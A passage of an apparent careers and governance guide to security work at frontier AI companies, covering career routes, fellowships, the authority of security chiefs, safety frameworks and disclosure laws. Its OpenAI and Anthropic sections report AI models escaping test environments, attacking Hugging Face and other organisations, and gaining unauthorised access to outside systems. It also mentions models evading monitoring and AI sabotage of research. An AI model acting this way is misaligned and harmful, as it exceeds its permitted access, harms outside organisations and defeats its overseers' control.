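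| Cryptography | Engineer for encryption or verification systems | Designing keys, signatures and proofs | Inference, including small rounding differences between runs | Expecting the same calculation always to give exactly the same result |
| Intelligence work | Insider-risk investigator or threat analyst | Knowledge of how states recruit people and attack networks | Searching logs, and how researchers work | Relying on secrecy and formal authority |
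| Compliance | Security programme manager | Turning requirements into tasks and evidence | Which attacks each control would stop | Treating a passed audit as proof of security |

People with cloud backgrounds probably have the shortest route, since many of their daily tasks stay the same. Compliance staff have the longest route if they want to become engineers, but a company also needs people to coordinate the work its safety framework requires. A commenter under Bloomfield's review cautioned against spending years practising attacks to prepare for a job in defence, which is relevant to penetration testers.

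Whatever a candidate's background, 80,000 Hours says it helps to be able to work in the United States or, failing that, Britain, and to be eligible for a security clearance. It also values management experience, because the field has far more junior people than senior ones.

The hardest habit to change may be assuming that you don't need to defend against states. Bloomfield wrote that many companies and security professionals explicitly don't try to. This is sensible at a shoe retailer, where a foreign intelligence service has little to gain. At a frontier AI company, an engineer also has to consider whether a state could bribe the cloud provider's technician or get someone hired by a supplier. But newcomers shouldn't focus on spies so much that they neglect passwords and software updates. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic made a similar mistake.

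Researchers may have good reasons to resist security controls, since a two-hour wait for permission can waste an afternoon's experiment. Bloomfield thought that communicating well could matter as much as technical understanding, because security staff regularly ask colleagues to change how they work. Anthropic's guide to its security teams favours tools that make the secure way of working the easy one. For example, an engineer might watch a research team work for a day, build a faster approved route to the data, and only then close the old one.

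AI companies also rebuild their systems every few months as new chips and models arrive. A company may replace a cluster soon after an engineer has spent a year securing it by hand, so it's better to write controls as code that applies automatically to each new cluster. OpenAI similarly wants its detection engineers to decide what a new system must record, and how staff would respond to an attack on it, before the system goes into use.

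### Advice, grants and fellowships

Chaver recommends contacting Heron, which specialises in information-security careers, and applying directly to employers. Her employer, Coefficient Giving, offers career-transition grants to people who need time to retrain or develop a project. A grant can make sense for someone with a clear plan and no savings, but an engineer who can study in the evenings probably doesn't need one.

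*Heron AI Security Fellowship* describes a part-time research programme that would suit people who want to test their interest before leaving their jobs. Experienced security professionals work in small teams with expert advisers and need no AI background. *Applications Open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship*, from Apart Research and Atlas Computing, announces another part-time option for people who specialise in mathematically proving that software is correct.

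Anthropic's fellowship is the clearest route into a frontier company. More than 200 people have taken part across all its research areas since early 2025, and over 35% of those from past cohorts later joined Anthropic full-time. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists AI security among the tracks for January 2027. Anthropic selects strong candidates who might have found similar jobs without the fellowship, so the 35% figure doesn't measure how much the fellowship improved their chances.

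| Route | Terms | Whether it still operates |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's career advice | Individual advice for security professionals | Heron was active in early 2026; candidates should check that it is taking new people |
| Heron's fellowship | 4 months, 8–30 hours a week, $1,000–2,000 per completed stage | Applications closed in December 2025; a later round is unconfirmed |
| Coefficient Giving's transition grants | Decision usually within six weeks | Open until further notice, as of an update in May 2026 |
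| Anthropic's security fellowship | 4 months full-time, $3,850 a week in 2026 | Running; the deadline for January 2027 was 18 October |
| AI Security Bootcamp | 7 days in Singapore, free with accommodation | Applications closed in March 2026; a later course is unconfirmed |

According to the May update, Coefficient Giving would for several weeks assess applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs similar grants. Anthropic's terms come from its advert for the May and July 2026 cohorts. Fellows needed permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and Anthropic didn't sponsor visas.

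Paid courses are harder to justify. The University of Warwick's *AI Security Safety Bootcamp 2026* charged £3,000 for eight weeks, with accommodation extra for standard participants. It might be worthwhile for someone whose employer will pay, but anyone paying their own way could learn the basics for free.

Meeting people in the field is often more useful than another certificate. The AI Security Forum brings together people from AI, security and policy, and its advisers include Clinton and Dan Lahav of Irregular. 80,000 Hours describes the field as small and closely connected, centred on London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and says word of good work spreads quickly.

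### Drawbacks

80,000 Hours warns that many AI safety employers are small and have few staff with practical security experience, so a new hire may get little useful feedback. In *Security Operations Engineer*, for example, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research wanted one person to build its London office's operational security from scratch. That job is attractive to someone experienced but risky for anyone who hasn't done it before. Lack of feedback is probably less of a problem at OpenAI or Anthropic, which have teams of experienced engineers.

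Methods are also unsettled. A person may have to choose the problem, invent a way to solve it and judge whether the solution is good. 80,000 Hours adds that what they build might not be used much. But Chaver says people who choose the wrong problem can switch fairly easily, because the techniques overlap.

Some work dates quickly because AI changes so fast. A tool that detects one model's attempts to evade monitoring may be useless against the next model. Skills in limiting permissions and isolating untrusted programs should stay useful much longer, since both are older than language models and apply to any software. A newcomer who spends most of their time on these general skills will lose less when a particular tool becomes obsolete.

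### A cloud security engineer with eight years' experience

Suppose an engineer earns $210,000 at an American bank, writes Python regularly and has never trained a model. Her salary and the timings below are illustrative.

1. In the first week, she compares her record with several current adverts and marks every requirement she can support with something she built. She applies at once for jobs that need no AI knowledge.
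2. Over the next ten weeks, she spends eight hours a week on the topics in the earlier table. She also contacts Heron and 80,000 Hours for advice.
3. As her main project, she runs a small open-weight model in a cloud account and designs the permissions so that no single person can copy its weights. She writes up the remaining weaknesses, which gives her something to present in interviews.
4. Over the following three months, she makes about 15 applications to AI companies, cloud providers and smaller security firms. She practises coding tests at the same time.
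5. She resigns only after accepting an offer.

Her first job would likely be as an infrastructure security engineer. OpenAI has advertised one at $266,000 to $445,000 plus shares, so even the bottom of the range would raise her salary by $56,000. Anthropic's senior role pays $405,000 to $485,000, but she may not qualify if she spent much of her eight years configuring systems instead of building them. The move would take about 80 hours of study and perhaps a few hundred dollars for computing.

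Anthropic's fellowship would be a less natural choice. It pays about $66,700 for four months, close to the $70,000 she would earn at the bank over the same period. But she would have to leave a secure job with no promise of another afterwards, and the programme is aimed at research, so it makes sense mainly if she wants to become a researcher.

An applicant who goes six months without reaching a final interview should reconsider her approach. If she keeps failing coding tests, three months of programming practice will help more than another AI course. If employers reject her before the first interview, a job securing AI clusters at a cloud provider could give her the missing experience. She should also reconsider if she gets an offer but can't find out which systems she would protect, since an ordinary office-security job may do little more for frontier AI than her current one.

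### A new graduate

A computer science graduate with no security experience has a much longer route into the field. For its *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection and Response* role, OpenAI seeks mid-level and senior candidates with at least five years' experience. Anthropic also uses Claude for first-line work in application security, which removes some tasks that a beginner might once have done.

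80,000 Hours suggests that people early in their careers join a research fellowship or quickly become expert in one narrow subject. In his 2023 review, Bloomfield emphasised spending the first few years somewhere that already does security well and has experienced people to learn from. A graduate can apply for both fellowships and jobs of this kind, because a fellowship application takes days and a rejection does little harm.

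1. In his final year, he applies for fellowships and for entry-level defensive security jobs at technology companies, banks and security firms. He practises with hacking competitions and by building and securing a small web server.
2. If he gets a good fellowship, he takes it, but keeps in touch with ordinary employers in case it doesn't lead to a job.
3. Otherwise, he spends about three years in a conventional job. He learns to investigate incidents, write reliable software and manage cloud permissions, and studies AI in his spare time.
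4. In his fourth or fifth year, he applies for mid-level jobs at AI companies or for a part-time research programme.

The likely first job is security analyst or junior security engineer at an ordinary company. Bloomfield considers certifications optional but says that one such as CompTIA Security+ may help someone get a first interview, especially someone without a degree. People who can't get a security job at first can also learn useful skills in IT support or software.

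If someone takes a junior security job at $80,000 a year when he could earn $105,000 in software, he gives up $75,000 before tax over three years. A four-month Anthropic fellowship would pay him more than twice what the security job would over the same period. But fellowships can offer less guidance than a beginner expects. MATS's *Daniel Kang* describes a security and verification stream with half an hour of individual mentoring a week, which would suit someone who can already work independently.

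A graduate who has no security job after six months should take a job in cloud operations or software and try again later. A year into a security job, they should check what they spend their time on. In *Information security*, a junior consultant who had worked on five projects in a year concluded that the time spent on paperwork would have been better spent on something else. One person's experience doesn't show what consulting is usually like, but a graduate who is learning only how to fill in forms should change jobs.

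The most important decision for someone in a conventional security job comes after about three years. If they have built systems that other people rely on and handled real incidents, they can start preparing for frontier jobs. If AI tools have taken over most of their work and their employer isn't giving them anything harder, two more years there are unlikely to qualify them. Someone who graduates in 2027 would not have five years' experience until 2032. If they expect the most dangerous period to come well before then, they have a strong reason to try for a fellowship first, even though the conventional job would probably make them a better security engineer.

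## How much authority security staff have inside AI companies

Fixing a security weakness at an AI company usually changes how other people work. Restricting access to a shared code repository slows researchers down, and monitoring a test more closely can delay a release. Whether the fix happens therefore depends on how much authority the security team has and who can overrule it.

### Where the authority comes from

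Security staff's authority depends heavily on whom the chief information security officer (CISO) reports to. A CISO who reports to the chief executive can take a dispute directly to the person who will settle it. One who reports to the head of product first has to persuade someone whose own success depends on releasing models on time, and who can choose not to raise the problem with the chief executive.

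Budget matters less to security teams at frontier developers than at poorer companies, because frontier developers can afford tools and contractors. But many fixes require changes to systems that other teams own. A CISO who has a large budget but can't require those teams to spend time on fixes may document problems well without getting them fixed.

The right to block something is most useful when it is narrow and software enforces it, because then nobody has to win an argument each time it applies. In security plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) listed a security team review of infrastructure changes and an employee's approval before anyone gets access to weights.

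Stopping a whole model is much harder. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework, decide whether the risks of developing or releasing a model are acceptable. The head of security has no separate vote and would have to convince them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway.

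A CISO can still influence directors by meeting them regularly without the chief executive present. If the chief executive edits the CISO's slides first, the board may never hear that the two disagree.

The law gives a CISO a strong reason to refuse to hide a breach. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation by concealing a breach, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. A CISO who cites this case will be hard to overrule on whether to report an incident, but the case is much less help in getting the money or time to prevent one.

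Informal power often matters more than formal authority. Researchers cooperate more readily with a security team that has already made their work easier. Some executives reconsider a risk when a CISO asks them to sign a document accepting it until a set date. Security staff probably have the most influence in the weeks after an incident, when people don't want to be blamed for refusing their next request.

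### A restriction on code, from proposal to outcome

Suppose 1,000 researchers at a company can read nearly all its code, and the security team proposes limiting each of them to the projects they work on. Disputes over proposals like this are common.

| Stage | Who decides | How someone can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| The security team writes a proposal | The CISO | The CISO's manager decides not to take it further |
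| One research group tries it | The group's manager | The manager declines, or agrees only after the next release |
| Engineers build the new permissions | The head of engineering | The engineers go to a product launch instead |
| Researchers object to the full version | The chief executive | The chief executive accepts the risk and keeps the old system |
| The CISO appeals | A board committee | The directors side with the chief executive |
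| The restriction takes effect | Whoever grants exceptions | Exceptions gradually restore the old access |

The chief executive's decision is the most visible, but the proposal can fail without anyone openly rejecting it. The head of engineering can agree with it and never assign anyone to it. Exceptions can also undo it after everyone thinks the argument is over. If 50 of a company's 1,000 researchers get a permanent exception each month, half of the researchers will have their old access back after ten months.

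When the dispute reaches the chief executive, the CISO needs an estimate of what the restriction costs. If it takes 15 minutes out of each researcher's eight-hour day, the company loses the equivalent of 31 researchers, or about $31 million a year if each costs $1 million in pay and computing. If the restriction also lowers the yearly chance of a serious theft by one percentage point, it pays for itself if such a theft would cost more than about $3.1 billion. An executive who counts only the company's own losses may estimate less than that, while one who also counts the harm to everyone else will probably estimate far more.

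### OpenAI's history of warnings

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. Executives told staff and the board that April but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and appeared to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The *New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024.

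Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future models at OpenAI, wrote a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. By his account, he shared it with colleagues and then, after a serious security incident, with some board members. He says this angered the company's leaders and that he received a formal warning for it.

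OpenAI fired him in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He says he had sent three outside researchers a document about safety planning, with the sensitive parts removed, for comments. He also says the company told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his departure, that it disagreed with his description of its security, and that it had dealt with the 2023 breach and informed the board before he joined.

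Both sides agree that he raised security concerns and that OpenAI dismissed him over information he shared outside the company. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have treated the same leak more leniently if he had never written to the board, but other employees could still conclude that writing to directors was risky.

That September, OpenAI gave a board committee on safety and security the power to delay a model's release. This power is less useful against problems that arise while a model is still being tested, as they did in 2026.

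Some months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries this account from the *New York Times*, whose reporters saw the messages.

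This is the clearest public example of a company putting its release schedule ahead of a security request. The emails make the evidence stronger than recollections alone would be. However, nobody has shown that more monitoring would have stopped the escapes. OpenAI said it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems, according to a summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

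In a November Reuters investigation, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that staff had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 (relayed in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Some staff came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information relatively easily.

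The main example was a "monorepo", a single repository that held most of OpenAI's code. Anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Its size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

In 2026, researchers at the security start-up Hacktron started from a flaw in OpenAI's community forum and reached the monorepo in less than 72 hours, according to *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026). They proposed one harmless change to prove they had access, and stopped without reading the source code.

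In August, the month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, one of Reuters' sources said. Sottiaux is a senior executive who oversees product development and recently took charge of an effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems. A CISO could hardly have moved those engineers alone, because CISOs don't usually control other departments' staff.

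The move may have been temporary. OpenAI described a "sprint" involving 25% of its product engineers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). On 2 November OpenAI announced another, in which researchers from Cathedral, the start-up that broke into Anthropic's business software, would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. It also promised to more than quadruple its rewards for critical flaws. A sprint can fix many existing problems, but somebody has to maintain the fixes after the engineers return to their products.

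OpenAI told Reuters that it is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said its recent actions show its security programme "doing its job: identifying risks and responding decisively". The company said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled repositories, and that its monorepo contains only part of its code and no model weights. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

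Reuters' sources are anonymous, and some of what they describe is several years old. Still, OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive work and begun regular reviews, which suggests that at least some of the complaints were fair. The order of events also suggests that a public attack by its own models did more to change the company's practices than years of internal argument. The company may also have acted because AI agents made the open code store more dangerous and because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The hidden recorder can't explain the August move because it wasn't found until September.

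### Security as a condition of training or release

Security staff can rely on a safety framework instead of persuasion if it forbids the company to train or release a model until certain protections are in place. A CISO can then say that the company has already made the decision. Anthropic made the strongest promise of this kind and has weakened it twice.

| Period | What Anthropic promised | Which insiders it covered |
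|---|---|---|
| Until May 2025 | Not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection | ASL-3 explicitly left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
| May 2025 to February 2026 | The same | ASL-3 left out all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state |
| Since February 2026 | To maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, with stronger security as a recommendation for the whole industry | For the most capable models, the recommendation covers every insider, including the chief executive |

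Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains the May 2025 promise and also narrowed the policy's coverage of insiders. Anthropic called the narrowing minor. It argued that the danger ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model to help make weapons. It considered this more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft, and said few employees were capable of stealing the model. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic was more worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

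Critics objected that the company had quietly weakened the requirement about a week before announcing that it had met it. They also pointed out that outsiders did not know how many employees had enough access to count as "sophisticated" insiders.

The critics have the better argument on timing. Anthropic may be right that most would-be weapon makers will try to get around a model's safeguards instead of stealing it. But although few employees could steal it, one of them could give the weights to a state or publish them, and then any number of people could use a copy without safeguards. The change also removed a requirement that an insider-risk manager could have cited when asking for staff.

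Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework mattered more. GovAI notes that the older version included a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that commitment for fear of losing ground to less careful developers. It now recommends security of roughly RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research, but says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

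Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It promises a similar delay if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and its own are worse. Security staff will seldom be able to use either condition, because leading companies usually have similar capabilities and don't know much about each other's defences.

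The company's own description of its controls is a more practical tool. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with its published risk reports, or to track and report noteworthy departures. An engineer who finds that a described control doesn't exist can report the problem anonymously, and to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic has to investigate, protect the engineer from retaliation and give the board quarterly updates. It must tell the board promptly if it confirms a serious safety risk, but can choose whether to tell the public.

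In July 2026 Anthropic also dropped its requirement to show the complete risk report to all staff with regular clearance. It must now show it to at least 200 people, and other cleared staff still get a version with few redactions. This is good compartmentalisation, but it means fewer people can spot errors in the full report.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also requires stronger security as models become more dangerous. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decisions. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends security levels based on RAND's, but whether the company adopts them depends partly on what other developers do. At all three companies, competition can weaken the security requirements,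 and executives judge when it has.

A framework with formal powers doesn't guarantee good security. Anthropic attributed its models' unauthorised access to outside systems in the summer of 2026 partly to "a failure of operational security".

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, from November to January, although its framework no longer required a pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks a very substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

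He might extend the six-week delay if progress on security and safety is unsatisfactory in January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models while it improved its filters against misuse, and limited employees' use of another model while it strengthened monitoring.

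This is good evidence that security concerns can delay a major training run at Anthropic, but weaker evidence that security staff can, because Amodei did not say who proposed the delay or whether anyone in security could have insisted on it. The January review could still give the CISO unusual influence if the company has set specific goals that the new protections must meet. Six weeks is enough time to close known gaps and reduce access, but far too little to build protection against a leading state.

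Critics thought the delay was too small for a different reason. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also favoured pausing AI research as soon as possible. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages competitors to race towards very powerful AI while setting them an inadequate example on safety.

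### The case for speed

Executives may have good reasons to overrule a security team. A company that falls far behind may give up the lead to a less careful competitor and lose the money and influence it needs to improve anyone's security. Amodei writes that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field.

Reuters noted that the companies' relatively open research practices help them recruit staff and encourage creative work. Strict controls can also make security worse if people respond by copying files to less secure places.

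Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The pressure he described is real, but it doesn't justify every refusal of a security request. Stopping training for a year would seriously hurt a company's competitive position, while monitoring a test properly might take days. When an executive says that competition makes a control impossible, the CISO should ask how long it would take and whether a faster version would prevent most of the danger.

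### What outside pressure adds

Former intelligence chiefs can help a CISO be heard. As an OpenAI director, Paul Nakasone can question executives and vote, and he knows what a state attacker can do. Anthropic's national security advisory council, which also includes former senator Roy Blunt according to Constantin, can only advise. A CISO can ask any of these people to support a request, but needs their agreement to invoke their authority. None of them can safely rely on executives alone for information.

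Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for companies to have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as internal controls on models, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

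A CISO can use the accord to ask for a direct line to that committee and a deadline for each fix. But the accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, although President Trump called it morally binding. Its internal controls mainly concern what models can do and whether they break into other systems, so an executive could argue that the accord doesn't cover a researcher's access to code. Judging by the December reminder from the director of national intelligence, the government treats the accord as a real commitment.

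Anthropic has also given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models so that they can evaluate risks from inside. Such evaluators may notice a weakness that managers have played down, but they also add to the number of people the security team has to protect the models from.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, strengthens a CISO's position. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders, and each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework requires two people to approve access to weights, a CISO can tell an executive that dropping this rule without changing the framework would break the law. The company can lawfully weaken the framework, but it must publish and explain important changes within 30 days.

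The law doesn't set a minimum level of security. It requires companies to report critical incidents within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a company might never have to report that a spy had copied its model.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, a group that probably includes many security staff. They can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections might have helped someone in Aschenbrenner's position who wrote to the board, but they would not cover an employee who sent confidential plans to outside researchers for comments.

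New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are tiny for a frontier company, so a CISO will be more persuasive pointing to the investigation and bad publicity that would come with them. The short deadline also helps a CISO argue for good logs and on-call staff, because a company can't meet it without them.

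Investors put more pressure on a company as its value grows. Since listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic has had to disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of judging it material, which broadly means important to a reasonable investor. A theft of its leading model's weights would almost certainly qualify. Public companies must also describe each year how their managers and directors oversee cybersecurity risks. A CISO can refuse to approve an inaccurate statement, and company lawyers have good reason to take the refusal seriously.

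These disclosure rules work much better for incidents than for weaknesses. A company can warn in general terms that spies may target it and still leave its code open to every researcher. Investors may even prefer this if other people would bear most of the harm from a theft.

Amodei has suggested that Congress could let the government decide when a company must pause training. Until Congress does, a CISO can use outside rules to insist on honesty and prompt reporting, but can stop a model over weak security only if the company's leaders agree.

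### Questions to ask before joining

Candidates for senior jobs can ask most of these questions in an interview, and candidates for junior jobs can ask a future manager simpler versions.

| Question | What a good answer includes |
|---|---|
| Whom does the head of security report to? | Someone who isn't mainly responsible for releasing products |
| When did a security concern last delay a release or training run? | A real example, with how long the delay lasted and who approved it |
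| What can the security team block by itself? | Specific rights, such as refusing access to weights or disconnecting a machine |
| Who can overrule it, and who keeps the record? | A named executive, a written reason and a date for reviewing the decision |
| How often does the head of security meet directors without the chief executive? | Regular meetings, not only after an incident |
| Which engineers will fix what the team finds? | People with time set aside for it, or a firm promise from the teams that own the systems |
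| How many exceptions to the main controls exist today? | A number, with an owner and an expiry date for each |
| Which attackers is the company not trying to stop? | A clear answer, including which insiders |
| What happened to the last person who took a complaint to the board? | A changed decision or a reasoned refusal, without damage to the person's career |

Some honest answers have to be vague, because a company shouldn't tell an applicant exactly where its defences are weak. An interviewer can still explain how the company settles disagreements without naming the systems involved. If nobody can think of a decision that security changed, the role probably has less authority than its title suggests.

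A candidate should talk to someone who has left the security team and read the terms that would apply on leaving. In 2024, after a public outcry, OpenAI dropped exit agreements that had barred former staff from criticising the company. Anthropic promises not to impose agreements that stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Neither policy permits former employees to reveal confidential security details, so candidates should find out before signing which regulators and directors they could lawfully tell if they needed to object.
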